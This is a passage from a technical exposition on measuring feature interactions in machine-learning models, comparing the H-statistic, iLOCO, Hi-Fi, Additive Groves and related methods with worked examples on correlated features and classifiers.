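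Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) use a simpler comparison called PINT in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. They shuffle the outcomes, refit the model, and measure how strongly each feature appears to interact with the others. After 100 or 200 repetitions, they flag a feature if its interaction strength in the original data exceeds the 95th percentile of the strengths from the shuffled data. They describe this as a detection procedure, not a formal test. Its false-positive rate is at most 5% if the algorithm is no more likely to find a spurious interaction in the real data than in the shuffled data.

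PINT shuffles the outcomes, which removes the features' separate effects along with their interactions. Random forests pull predictions towards the average, and Inglis and colleagues found that this creates weak apparent interactions between features that have only separate effects. These artefacts cannot arise in data without any effects, so PINT may report them as real interactions. The bootstrap keeps the separate effects, so it should reproduce the artefacts.

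### Friedman and Popescu's planted interactions

The simulated data with 100 features, on which allowing interactions cut the error from 0.61 to 0.49, came from the target

$$9\prod_{j=1}^{3} e^{-3(1-x_j)^2} - 0.8\,e^{-2(x_4 - x_5)} + 2\sin^2(\pi x_6) - 2.5(x_7 - x_8)$$

plus noise with half the target's standard deviation. Each feature took the values 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 with equal probability. Both of the errors include the noise. Measured against the noise-free target, the error was 0.18 for the full model and 0.43 for the one with separate effects only.

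Friedman and Popescu computed H-statistics for the first ten features, eight of which affected the response, and subtracted the mean from ten bootstrap runs. The one-against-all statistics were high for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, somewhat lower for $x_4$ and $x_5$, and no higher than expected by chance for the others. In the pairwise statistics, $x_1$ interacted with $x_2$ and $x_3$, while $x_4$ and $x_5$ interacted only with each other. Among the triples that contained $x_1$ and $x_2$, only the one with $x_3$ had a high statistic. These were exactly the interactions that they had built into the simulated data.

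The design made this easier than usual because the features were independent and the interactions were either strong or absent. Friedman and Popescu note that real targets seldom have such a sharp distinction.

The three-way product also contains pairwise interactions. The exact $H^2$, calculated from the formula for the target, is 0.20 for the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ and 0.05 for the triple. The pairwise interactions matter because Friedman and Popescu look for a three-way interaction only after a feature has shown pairwise interactions with at least two others. For the function $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1z_2z_3$, every pairwise H is zero, so the search would end before testing the triple. The one-against-all $H^2$ is 1/4 for each feature, so a high one-against-all value for a feature with no pairwise interactions is a good reason to compute the three-variable statistics anyway.

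The results on real data were less clear. For the Boston house values that Oh later used, the error was 0.33 with interactions and 0.37 without. The number of rooms interacted with air pollution and the pupil-teacher ratio. The share of lower-status residents interacted with pollution and with distance to employment centres, and house values rose sharply where both the share and the distance were very small. The most important rule in the model applies to such neighbourhoods and adds about $10,000 to the predicted value, but it covers only five, all in Back Bay and Beacon Hill. The interaction between status and distance may therefore depend largely on five rows of data.

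### H and iLOCO on the same functions

The table compares the two approaches on the functions used for the leave-out scores, assuming independent, balanced inputs, a perfect model and squared error.

| Function | $H^2$ of a pair | $H^2$ of one feature against all | $H^2$ of the triple | iLOCO score of a pair | iLOCO score of the triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/3 | 1/3 | none | 1/16 | none |
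| XOR | 1 | 1 | none | 1/4 | none |
| AND of three bits | 1/3 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Three-bit XOR | 0/0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $z_1z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_3$ | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1z_2z_3$ | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The last two functions have identical pairwise iLOCO scores, but their pairwise H-values are at opposite ends of the scale. Partial dependence averages over the third feature, so H measures the joint effect of two features when the third is unknown. The iLOCO score also includes larger interactions that contain both features.

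With independent features and an accurate model, the square of the unnormalised H is $V_{jk}$, so subtracting it from the iLOCO score leaves the contribution of larger interactions that include both features. For the AND of three bits, this is 1/32 − 1/64 = 1/64, the variance of the three-way term. With real models, the difference also includes the errors of both estimates, so a small difference is weak evidence of a larger interaction.

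The pairwise statistic $H_{12}^2$ is undefined for three-bit XOR. The partial dependence on any one or two bits is constant, so both the numerator and the denominator are zero. The one-against-all and three-variable statistics are both 1, because the whole function is a three-way interaction.

In a random sample the bits are not perfectly balanced, so the estimated partial dependence is not quite flat, and the ratio can be large. Writing the bits as +1 and −1, and using a bar for the average over the sample, the estimate is approximately

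$$\hat H_{12}^2 \approx 1 + \frac{\overline{z_2z_3}^{\,2} + \overline{z_1z_3}^{\,2}}{\overline{z_3}^{\,2}}.$$

All three averages are small random numbers of similar size, so the estimate exceeds 1, and in about half of all samples it exceeds 4. *hstats* attributes values above 1 to unrealistic combinations of features, but here they come from sampling error alone. The unnormalised version works much better. With 500 rows it is typically about 0.04, which is small next to the function's standard deviation of 0.5.

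The two approaches also differ when a model has learned an interaction that the target doesn't contain. In an earlier example, the target was $x_1$ plus noise and the fitted model was $x_1 + 0.3\,x_3x_4$. The partial dependence on $x_3$ or $x_4$ alone is flat, so $H_{34}^2 = 1$, and the unnormalised version is 0.3. Retraining without $x_3$, $x_4$ or both lowers the error by 0.09, so the iLOCO score is −0.09 − 0.09 + 0.09 = −0.09. Both scores are correct, because the model does multiply the two features but this doesn't help it predict.

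H is therefore better for describing a model that is already in use, such as a bank's credit model. It also works on rows without outcomes, such as recent applicants who have not yet had time to repay or default. iLOCO is more relevant for deciding which features to measure together in future, because H cannot distinguish a useful interaction from fitted noise. Neither can find an interaction that the learning algorithm cannot represent.

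### Where an interaction occurs and what form it takes

H and iLOCO reduce an interaction to one number, while two newer methods describe it in more detail. One of them, the GADGET algorithm of Herbinger and colleagues, can start from the individual curves behind a partial dependence plot. Each curve shows the model's output for one row as we vary one feature, and the partial dependence is the average of these curves. If we shift every curve to have a mean of zero, the curves coincide when the feature has no interactions and spread out when it does. With independent features, dividing the numerator of the one-against-all $H_j^2$ by the number of rows gives the average squared spread. GADGET then splits the data as a decision tree would, at the feature and value that reduce the spread the most.

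In one example, the target is $3x_1$ when $x_3$ is positive and $-3x_1$ otherwise, plus $x_3$ and noise. The features are uniform between −1 and 1. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is nearly flat because the two slopes cancel. A single split at $x_3 \approx 0$ removed about 98% of the spread in the curves for $x_1$. For the exact function, $x_1$ and $x_3$ have an $H^2$ of 0.9 and an iLOCO score of 3. Both scores detect the interaction, but only the split shows that the effect of $x_1$ reverses.

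GADGET does not solve the problem for three-bit XOR. If we split on $x_2$, half of the curves for $x_1$ on each side still rise and half still fall, because the direction also depends on $x_3$. No single split reduces the spread, so an algorithm that chooses one split at a time has no basis for continuing. Herbinger and colleagues recovered a nested interaction of up to four features in most runs of a simulation, but in that simulation the first split already removed some of the spread.

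*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger et al., 2026) also describes the form of each pairwise interaction. It divides the range of a feature $x_1$ into short intervals and records, for each row, how much the prediction changes when $x_1$ moves from one end of the row's interval to the other. These changes are the basis of accumulated local effects, an alternative to partial dependence that stays closer to realistic rows. In each interval, *SAILS* then fits an additive model that predicts the changes from the other features. If the curve for $x_2$ is not flat, the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$, so the two interact.

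Comparing the curves across intervals sorts interactions into those linear in the chosen feature, other products of two one-feature functions, and everything else. The measures used for this separated the three types perfectly in 30 repetitions with 1,000 rows, independent features and only pairwise interactions. The test used the true function, which is easier to work with than a fitted model.

Their p-values are much less informative than the curves. Heiß and colleagues call them a heuristic, because the changes come from a deterministic model and have no random noise to test against. In a model of hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, all six other features had significant interactions with solar radiation, with p-values between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-250}$. The curves showed, for example, that strong sun combined with high temperature raised predicted consumption, probably because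 of cooling.

The additive models also limit SAILS to interactions between pairs of features. If the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ with independent features centred on zero, the change with respect to $x_1$ is proportional to $x_2x_3$. That product averages to zero at every value of $x_2$ and at every value of $x_3$, so both curves are flat and the method detects nothing. Heiß and colleagues recommend checking how much of the variation in the changes the additive models explain. Here the additive models explain none of it, so the check would at least reveal an interaction of three or more features.

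## Correlated features and redundancy

Suppose a dataset contains the same useful feature twice, such as a house's floor area in square metres and in square feet. Let the target be $x_1$ plus noise, where $x_1$ has variance 1 and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. Retraining without one of the two columns leaves the error unchanged, while retraining without both raises the squared error by 1. The iLOCO score is therefore 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A variance cannot be negative, so the score no longer measures superset variance when features are correlated.

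A copy can also hide a real interaction. Let the target be the XOR of two fair bits $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $x_3$ be a copy of $x_2$. Leaving out $x_1$ raises the error by 1/4, leaving out $x_2$ alone leaves it unchanged, and leaving out both raises it by 1/4. The pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3) therefore score zero, while the pair of copies (2, 3) scores −1/4. If we treat the two copies as one feature and remove them together, that feature and $x_1$ score 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/4, the same as XOR without the copy. This works only if we know which features to group.

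### Negative scores as a sign of correlation

Little and colleagues propose treating a negative iLOCO score as a sign that two features are individually important but correlated. Because such features can replace each other, an analyst who looks only at LOCO may miss them, whereas the pair's iLOCO score is strongly negative. Allen, as mentioned earlier, goes further and takes a negative score to rule out an interaction between the two.

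One simulation used an additive target in which features 1 and 2 had the same coefficient $b$ and a correlation of 0.3 or 0.9. It measured how often the pair (1, 2) had the most negative iLOCO score of all pairs, and how often LOCO ranked features 1 and 2 above all the others. As $b$ grew, iLOCO consistently identified the pair, while LOCO often failed to rank both features at the top, especially at the higher correlation.

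LOCO fails because the correlation between features 1 and 2 shrinks their LOCO values. Each has a value of $b^2(1 - r^2)$, where $r$ is the correlation, and this is only $0.19b^2$ at $r = 0.9$. If the other three useful features had coefficients of about 2, as in the basic set-up, their LOCO values were about 4, and features 1 and 2 would overtake them only when $b$ exceeded about 4.6.

iLOCO had an easier task, because (1, 2) was the only correlated pair and every other pair had an expected score of about zero. The simulation shows that the score can find a correlated pair in an additive model. It did not include correlated features that interact, features whose effects offset each other, or a useless feature that is correlated with a useful one.

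### Scores for correlated normal features

We can work out these cases exactly. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$, and let the target be $b(X_1 + X_2)$ plus noise. The loss is squared error, and each model is the best possible for its features.

Without $X_1$, the best model uses $X_2$ to predict it, which leaves a variance of $1 - r^2$ unexplained. Each single removal therefore costs $b^2(1 - r^2)$. Removing both costs the variance of $b(X_1 + X_2)$, which is $2b^2(1 + r)$. The score is

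$$\text{iLOCO}_{12} = 2b^2(1 - r^2) - 2b^2(1 + r) = -2b^2r(1 + r).$$

The interaction score is negative for positive $r$, as Little and colleagues expect. For negative $r$ it is positive, with a maximum of $0.5b^2$ at $r = -0.5$, even though the two features contribute additively to the target.

The sign of a correlation depends on how we code the features, and negative correlation is not unusual. Suppose house prices rise with size and fall equally fast with distance from the centre, and bigger houses tend to be farther out, with a correlation of 0.5. If we replace distance with closeness, both effects are positive and the correlation is −0.5. Size alone explains little of the price because bigger houses lose value by being farther out, and the same holds for distance. A model needs both features to separate their effects. The score is $0.5b^2$, which a user would mistake for an interaction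 between size and distance.

The product term $-2g_1g_2$ in the preprint's squared-error formula, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the separate effects, can produce this. For our target, it averages to $-2b^2r$ instead of zero. The exact score has an additional $-2b^2r^2$ because the preprint's reduced models only drop the missing feature's terms, while a retrained model also adjusts the remaining feature's coefficient.

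Now add a real interaction, so that the target is $b(X_1 + X_2) + cX_1X_2$ plus noise. Given $X_2$, the slope of $X_1$ is $b + cX_2$, so removing $X_1$ costs $(b^2 + c^2)(1 - r^2)$ on average. Removing both costs $2b^2(1 + r) + c^2(1 + r^2)$. The score becomes

$$\text{iLOCO}_{12} = -2b^2r(1 + r) + c^2(1 - 3r^2).$$

At $r = 0.3$, the additive part contributes $-0.78b^2$ to the score and the interaction contributes $+0.73c^2$. These cancel when $c^2 \approx 1.07b^2$, so the score can be zero even when the interaction's coefficient is as large as those of the separate effects. When $|r| > 0.58$, the interaction's own contribution is negative.

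| Target (plus noise) | Correlation | Cost of leaving out $X_1$ | Cost of leaving out $X_2$ | Cost of leaving out both | iLOCO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 + X_2$ | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 3.80 | −3.42 |
| $X_1 + X_2$ | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| $X_1$ | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.81 |
| $X_1X_2$ | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.81 | −1.43 |
| $X_1 + X_2 + 1.03X_1X_2$ | 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 3.76 | 0 |

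The proposed interpretation is correct only in the first row. In the third row, the score is negative although $X_2$ has no effect on the target. In the fourth, the score is negative even though the target is a pure interaction, which contradicts Allen's statement that features with a negative score don't interact.

Correlation between two features matters only if it remains once we know the other features. If $X_j$ and $X_k$ are correlated only because both depend on a third feature in the dataset, they are independent given that feature. The squared-error score is then an average variance of the interaction between them, so it cannot be negative and is zero for an additive target.

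The reverse can also happen. Suppose salary and bonus are independent with variance 1, the target is $b$ times their sum, and a third feature is a self-reported total with an error of variance 1. Leaving out salary raises the model's error by $b^2/2$, because the model can estimate salary from the reported total and the bonus. Leaving out bonus has the same effect, and leaving out both raises the error by $2b^2/3$. The pair scores $+b^2/3$ although the two features are uncorrelated and do not interact, so a user could not detect the problem from a table of pairwise correlations.

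### Synergy minus redundancy

Information theory gives a general account of these mixed results. With log loss, the amount by which a set of features lowers the lowest achievable loss is their conditional mutual information with the target. We write this as $I(Y; X_S \mid X_C)$, where $X_C$ stands for the features already in the model. If $R$ is the set of features other than $j$ and $k$, the three left-out error differences are

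$$\Delta_j = I(Y; X_j \mid X_k, X_R), \quad \Delta_k = I(Y; X_k \mid X_j, X_R), \quad \Delta_{jk} = I(Y; X_j, X_k \mid X_R).$$

We can add the pair to the model one feature at a time, so $\Delta_{jk} = I(Y; X_j \mid X_R) + I(Y; X_k \mid X_j, X_R)$. The last term equals $\Delta_k$ and cancels, which leaves

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = I(Y; X_j \mid X_k, X_R) - I(Y; X_j \mid X_R).$$

The score is therefore the information that $X_j$ adds when $X_k$ is available, minus the information it adds when $X_k$ is missing. When there are no other features, this is the interaction information that Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, uses to screen pairs of features for a compact classifier. Krishnamoorthy calls a pair synergistic if the value is positive and redundant if it is negative, but notes that the score mixes the two effects.

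Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that two features carry about the target into a unique part for each, a redundant part that either can supply, and a synergistic part that requires both. $X_j$ adds its unique part and the redundant part when $X_k$ is missing, but its unique part and the synergistic part when $X_k$ is available. Having $X_k$ therefore changes the contribution of $X_j$ by synergy minus redundancy.

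Suppose A, B and C are independent fair bits. One feature encodes A and B, the other encodes A and C, and the target has four classes, which encode A and the XOR of B and C. Each feature alone gives one bit of information about the target, namely A, and together they give two. Leaving out either feature loses one bit and leaving out both loses two, so the score is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, even though the pair has one bit of redundancy, from A, and one bit of synergy, from the XOR.

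Synergy in this sense is also broader than interaction. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent fair bits, treated as three classes. Under log loss, leaving out either bit raises the loss by 1 bit and leaving out both raises it by 1.5 bits, so the score is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 even though the target is additive. Under squared error, the score is zero.

The identity does support part of the reading that Little and colleagues propose. We can rewrite it as

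$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = I(X_j; X_k \mid Y, X_R) - I(X_j; X_k \mid X_R),$$

and mutual information is never negative. A negative score from perfect models therefore proves that the two features are dependent given the others. It does not prove that both are important or that they don't interact.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic shares

In 2024, Sebastiano Stramaglia's group in Bari introduced Hi-Fi, a method that uses retrained models to give each feature a unique, a redundant and a synergistic share. These three numbers can separate some of what a single score combines. Aghilar and colleagues later computed the same shares by masking. In Hi-Fi, the unique share is the smallest LOCO value that a feature has with any set of the other features. The other two shares come from comparing the feature's LOCO value alone with the smallest and largest values.

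Trying every set of other features takes too much computation, so Hi-Fi searches greedily. It adds the feature that lowers the LOCO value most, repeats this with the remaining features, and stops when chance could explain the change. A second search raises the value in the same way.

When the target is $X_1 + X_2$, we can calculate the shares exactly. At a correlation of $r = 0.9$, $X_1$ reduces the squared error by 3.61 alone and by 0.19 when $X_2$ is present, so its unique, redundant and synergistic shares are 0.19, 3.42 and 0. At $r = -0.5$, it reduces the error by 0.25 alone and by 0.75 when $X_2$ is present, so its shares are 0.25, 0 and 0.50. In both cases, the synergistic share minus the redundant share equals the iLOCO score.

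With only two features, there are two sets to compare, so at least one of the two shares is always zero and the shares add nothing to the pair score. In the last row of the table above, $X_1$ reduces the error by 1.88 with or without $X_2$, so both shares are zero despite a strong interaction and a positive correlation. The same happens in the example with bits A, B and C. Hi-Fi separates redundancy from synergy only when they appear with different sets of other features.

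This happens in the XOR example with a copied bit. The feature $x_2$ reduces the error by 1/4 if $x_1$ is present and the copy is absent, and by zero otherwise. Its synergistic share is 1/4, so Hi-Fi detects the interaction that the pair scores missed. Its redundant share is zero despite the exact copy, because the definition starts from what a feature achieves alone. The pair version that Aghilar and colleagues use would find both relations from retrained errors, with a synergy of 1/4 for the pair (1, 2) and a redundancy of 1/4 for the two copies.

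Ontivero-Ortega, Fania and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns*, extended Hi-Fi to single rows, so that a feature's row-level shares average to its overall shares. They first applied it to 6,497 wines, predicting a quality score from ten chemical measurements. Density had the largest unique share and was among the most redundant features. Density and residual sugar had the largest synergistic shares.

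They used linear regression, which cannot contain an interaction, so this synergy must come from correlation. A likely explanation is alcohol, which lowers the density of wine and was not among the ten measurements. Sugar raises density, so a model given the sugar content can estimate alcohol more accurately from density. The same mechanism explains the example of size and distance.

In their main application, Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues predicted mortality from Alzheimer's disease in 107 Italian provinces over five years, using 32 features and 535 rows. Ozone, fine particles (PM10) and nitrogen dioxide had the largest synergistic shares. Mortality from circulatory disease had the most predictive power of any feature, but most of that power was redundant with other features. The area of urban green space had a correlation of only −0.07 with Alzheimer's mortality but a noticeable synergy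 with the pollutants. The researchers suggest that green space may modulate the effects of pollution.

The analysis can't support that suggestion because the model was again a linear regression, which gives each pollutant the same effect however much green space a province has. The synergy shows only that green space helps the model use the pollution measurements, for instance by accounting for differences between provinces that would otherwise obscure them. Testing for modulation would require a model that allows it. The researchers also fitted and evaluated the models on the same rows, which contain each province five times, so some of the smaller shares may reflect overfitting.

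Shares computed from masked errors depend on how the fitted model splits its weight between copies. In the earlier example, the target is $x_1$ plus noise and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. If the model uses only $x_1$, masking gives $x_1$ a unique share of 2 and no redundant share. If the model uses the average of the two, masking gives each a unique share of 0.5 and a redundant share of 1, provided the replacement values for both come from the same background row. Retraining gives each feature a unique share of 0 and a redundant share of 1 for either starting model.

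Aghilar and colleagues also tested their masked shares on chest X-rays divided into 196 patches, and compared them with GradCAM, a standard method for highlighting the parts of an image that influence a classifier. Both methods were about equally good at placing their highest-rated point inside the region of interest. When the researchers removed patches in order of importance, the model's confidence fell faster with the masked-share ranking (an area under the curve of 0.269, against 0.332 for GradCAM). The regions found by masked shares overlapped slightly less with the marked regions than GradCAM's did. These tests measure whether the method finds important patches, but they don't check whether it correctly labels them as redundant or synergistic.

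The experiments with 196 patches covered only a fraction of the possible sets. Apart from sampling noise, this can only make the estimate of a feature's unique share too high, because the set that gives the smallest value may be missing. A positive estimate therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature provides something unique, but a clearly negative one is reliable.

### Forbidding a model to combine two features

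We can keep both features and forbid the model to combine them, instead of removing them. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, train one model without restrictions and another restricted to the form $f_{\setminus j}(x_{\setminus j}) + f_{\setminus k}(x_{\setminus k})$, which is Friedman and Popescu's definition of no interaction. If the features interact, the restricted model should have a higher held-out error.

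With squared error, independent features and the best possible models, this increase in error equals the iLOCO score. The restricted model can represent every functional ANOVA term except those containing both $j$ and $k$, so the error rises by the variance of those terms, known as the superset variance.

With correlated features the two measures differ. If the target is additive in $j$ and $k$, the restricted model can represent it exactly, so the increase is zero at any correlation. For the product $cX_1X_2$ of two normal features, the best additive approximation uses their squares, and the remaining error is

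$$c^2\,\frac{(1 - r^2)^2}{1 + r^2}.$$

This measure is never negative. It equals $0.81b^2$ in the case with $r = 0.3$ where iLOCO was exactly zero. At $r = 0.9$ it is only $0.02c^2$, because the product of two such similar features is almost the same as a sum of their squares. Correlation alone does not produce a false interaction, but detecting an interaction between strongly correlated features takes a lot of data.

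In practice, it is hard to find a learning algorithm that loses no accuracy when it is barred from modelling an interaction that does not exist. Sorokina and colleagues explain why a single decision tree is unsuitable. Two features can interact in a tree only if they appear on the same branch, so the obvious restriction is to ban each from any branch that already uses the other. If feature A is more important than B, the tree may split on A at the root and then never be able to use B. Its error then rises even if the effects of A and B simply add, and averaging many such trees does not help much.

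Their solution, Additive Groves, predicts with a sum of trees, each fitted to what the others leave unexplained. To test a pair, they do the following:

1. For each tree in the sum, train one version without feature $j$ and one without feature $k$.
2. Keep the version with the lower error on rows that were not in its training sample.
3. Retrain the trees in turn, starting with very small ones and letting them grow, until the predictions settle.
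4. Repeat this on 100 random resamples of the data and average the results.
5. Compare the held-out error with that of an unrestricted model trained in the same way.

The paper measures root mean squared error as a fraction of the target's standard deviation. Its interaction score is therefore on a different scale from iLOCO's, but is still zero for additive targets. In the house-price model with the interaction, the restricted model is off by 25 (in thousands) for every house, so this score is about 0.27, while the iLOCO score is 625. The paper's formula subtracts the errors in the wrong order, which would make interactions negative, but its results and threshold treat positive values as interactions. The threshold is three times the standard deviation of the unrestricted model's error across ten runs.

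One experiment used a simulated function of ten features, with 1,000 training rows. After two features with little or no effect were dropped, the method found six of the eight interacting pairs, though one was barely above the threshold. It reported no false interactions among the other 20 pairs. The features were apparently independent, so this experiment tests the method's sensitivity but not its behaviour under correlation.

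In a dataset of California house prices, latitude interacted strongly with longitude, and the number of rooms in a district interacted with its population. Rooms and population are correlated, but correlation alone cannot produce a positive result in this test if the models are good enough. Prices may depend on rooms per person, a ratio that is not additive in the two features. In records of house finches in the north-eastern United States, location interacted with year, which Sorokina and colleagues attribute to an eye disease that spread slowly across the region.

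Additive Groves can miss an interaction when one of the features has a close substitute. If $x_3$ is a close substitute for $x_2$, a model that is not allowed to combine $x_1$ with $x_2$ can combine $x_1$ with $x_3$ instead, and its error does not rise. Sorokina and colleagues therefore start by removing features one at a time, keeping only those whose removal clearly hurts accuracy. The result depends on the order in which they try the features, and either of two exact copies could remain, so they advise protecting from removal any feature the analyst specifically wants to test.

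### Spurious interactions in the H-statistic

Partial dependence ignores the correlation between features, so the joint partial dependence of $b(X_1 + X_2)$ is the sum of the two single-feature partial dependences at any value of $r$, and the exact H-statistic is zero. Correlation can still make H misleading because, as Friedman and Popescu warned, the fitted model may contain an interaction that the target lacks.

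Inglis and colleagues demonstrated this on the benchmark function from the previous section, in which $x_4$ and $x_5$ have separate linear effects. They replaced $x_5$ with $0.3x_5 + 0.7x_4$, which has a correlation of about 0.92 with $x_4$, and fitted a random forest to 1,000 rows. The unnormalised H showed a moderate interaction between the two features, although they do not interact in the target.

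Inglis and colleagues suspect the same problem in a model of 777 American colleges. A random forest predicted the number of new students with an $R^2$ of 0.96 on test data. The features with the highest H-values were the numbers of full-time undergraduates, applications and acceptances, which are strongly correlated. Plots of their joint partial dependence, restricted to the region that contains data, showed roughly linear surfaces, so the researchers conclude that the interactions are probably spurious.

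Empty regions can distort H even if the fitted model is reasonable where there are data. Sorokina and colleagues fitted Friedman's rule-based model to the additive function $x_1^3 + x_2^3$, with both features uniform between −10 and 10. They then deleted all rows in which both features were positive and fitted the model again. The estimated interaction rose from 0.024 to 0.082, although neither dataset contained one. Partial dependence, like masking, had to use predictions from the empty quarter, where the model was extrapolating.

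Friedman and Popescu's bootstrap compares H with its values on artificial additive data. It should correct for the effect of empty regions on H because the artificial data has the same empty regions. Sorokina and colleagues nevertheless found false positives when they tried it on five datasets generated from the additive function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. In three of them, H was more than three standard deviations from the bootstrap average. The test was small. Its targets also had no noise, so the bootstrap values of H may have varied so little that even a tiny difference in fit would look significant.

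Friedman and Popescu also tried to keep spurious interactions out of the model during training, using a method that works only for models built from trees. When choosing a tree's next split, the method multiplies the estimated benefit of any feature already used higher on the same branch by a factor greater than 1. A tree that has split on $x_1$ then tends to split on $x_1$ again instead of on a near copy of it. They recommend the largest factor that does not reduce accuracy on held-out data.

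Accuracy can't show whether such measures have succeeded, because models with very different interactions may predict almost equally well. For example, suppose the target is $x_1^2$ and the two features have a correlation of 0.99. The earlier model that computes $x_1x_2$ has a mean squared error of 0.02, or 1% of the target's variance, yet its $H^2$ is 1, while the correct model has an $H^2$ of 0. *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* recommends measuring interactions across a whole class of models with nearly equal accuracy, much as Fisher and colleagues do for the importance of single features. In this example $H^2$ would range from 0 to 1, so it could not show whether the target contains an interaction. The test behind Additive Groves could show that it doesn't, because an additive model can represent $x_1^2$ exactly and forbidding the interaction would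 not raise the error.

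## Interactions in nonlinear classifiers

Correlated features can make an additive target look as if it contains an interaction. In classification this can happen even when the features are independent, because a classifier has several outputs, and features that combine additively in one output can interact in another.

Most classifiers compute a score, convert it into a probability and then choose a class. In logistic regression, for example, the score $s$ is the log-odds of class 1, the probability is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and the classifier chooses class 1 if $p$ is above 1/2.

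In the H-statistic example, two bits each added 2 to log-odds that started at −4, and they interacted in probability but not in log-odds. The size of the interaction in probability depends on the starting log-odds. The last column of the table is the four-way subtraction from the house-price example, applied to probabilities.

| Log-odds when both bits are 0 | Probability with neither bit | With one bit | With both bits | Interaction in probability |
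|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The score is additive in all three rows. On the probability scale, the bits reinforce each other when class 1 is rare and partly replace each other when it is common. For smooth features with log-odds coefficients $b_j$ and $b_k$, the mixed derivative of the probability is $b_jb_k\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which changes sign at $p = 1/2$. Analysts at two hospitals could therefore find the same coefficients for two symptoms but disagree about whether the symptoms interact, only because the disease is more common at one hospital.

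The decision also depends on the starting log-odds. If they are −3, the decision is the AND of the two bits. If they are −1, it is the OR. If they are −5, it is always class 0.

Even the raw score is on different scales in different classifiers, because the best score depends on the training loss. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* describes AdaBoost, a boosting method that minimises the exponential loss $e^{-yF}$ for classes coded as $y = \pm1$. The best score under that loss is half the log-odds. For their own classifiers, Friedman and Popescu chose a loss that cuts off the score at −1 and 1 and then takes the squared error, which makes the best score $2p - 1$. The H-statistic of the raw score is therefore on the log-odds scale for a perfect AdaBoost model and on the probability scale for a perfect model trained with the other loss. For the bits in the first row of the table, it is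 zero for the AdaBoost model and positive for the other.

### A majority vote of three bits

Suppose the target is the majority vote of three independent fair bits, which is 1 when at least two of them are 1. The score $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - \tfrac32$ is a sum of single-feature terms and a constant, and it is positive exactly when the majority is 1. AdaBoost classifies by the sign of its score, so it can reproduce the vote perfectly even with single-split trees, each of which uses only one feature.

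The decision combines the bits. When $x_3 = 0$, the vote is the AND of the other two bits, and when $x_3 = 1$, it is their OR. To compute the iLOCO scores, we need the error of the best model for each set of features.

| Bits left out | Zero-one error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Two | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| All three | 1/2 | 1/4 |

With one bit missing, the other two agree half the time, which settles the vote. Otherwise the model has to guess, so its zero-one error is 1/4. With two bits missing, the vote matches the remaining bit three quarters of the time, so the zero-one error is still 1/4. The pair score is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/4 under zero-one error and 1/8 + 1/8 − 3/16 = 1/16 under squared error.

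The pairwise H-statistic is zero because averaging the vote over the third bit gives $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, which is additive. The positive interaction in AND and the negative one in OR cancel. In the functional ANOVA decomposition, each single-bit term has a variance of 1/16, the three-way term has a variance of 1/16, and the pairwise terms have none. The squared-error score of 1/16 for each pair therefore comes entirely from the three-way term.

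Under zero-one error, the scores are not superset variances. The triple score is 3/4 − 3/4 + 1/2 = 1/2, twice the pair score, but a superset variance cannot grow when we add a feature to the group, because fewer sets contain the larger group.

If the vote is a committee's, someone who knows two members' votes can predict the outcome just as accurately after forgetting one of them, which is why the zero-one score is so high. But two votes sometimes determine the outcome and one vote never does, so that person loses some certainty, which squared error penalizes.

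### An interaction that never changes the decision

The opposite failure occurs when an interaction changes the probability without moving it across 1/2. Suppose class 1 has probability 0.9 if two fair bits differ and 0.7 if they match. The probability depends only on the XOR of the bits, so $H^2$ is 1 on both the probability and log-odds scales.

The best decision is class 1 for every row, with or without the bits, so all four models have a zero-one error of 0.2 and the iLOCO score is zero. Under squared error, a model missing one or both bits predicts 0.8 for every row, which is 0.1 away from the true probability. Its error is therefore 0.01 higher than the full model's, and the score is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.01.

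If class 1 means that a borrower repays, a lender who approves every loan with a repayment probability above 1/2 can ignore this interaction, but a lender who sets interest rates needs to account for it because the risk of default is three times as high in one group as in the other.

### How the loss determines the score

Both examples follow from one formula. Let $\mu_C$ be the true probability of class 1 given the features in $C$. If the model makes the best possible prediction from those features, its expected loss is $E[G(\mu_C)]$, where the function $G$ depends on the loss:

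- for zero-one error, $G(p) = \min(p, 1-p)$;
- for squared error, $G(p) = p(1-p)$;
- for log loss, $G(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$.

The iLOCO score is then

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = E[G(\mu_{\setminus j})] + E[G(\mu_{\setminus k})] - E[G(\mu_{\setminus jk})] - E[G(\mu)],$$

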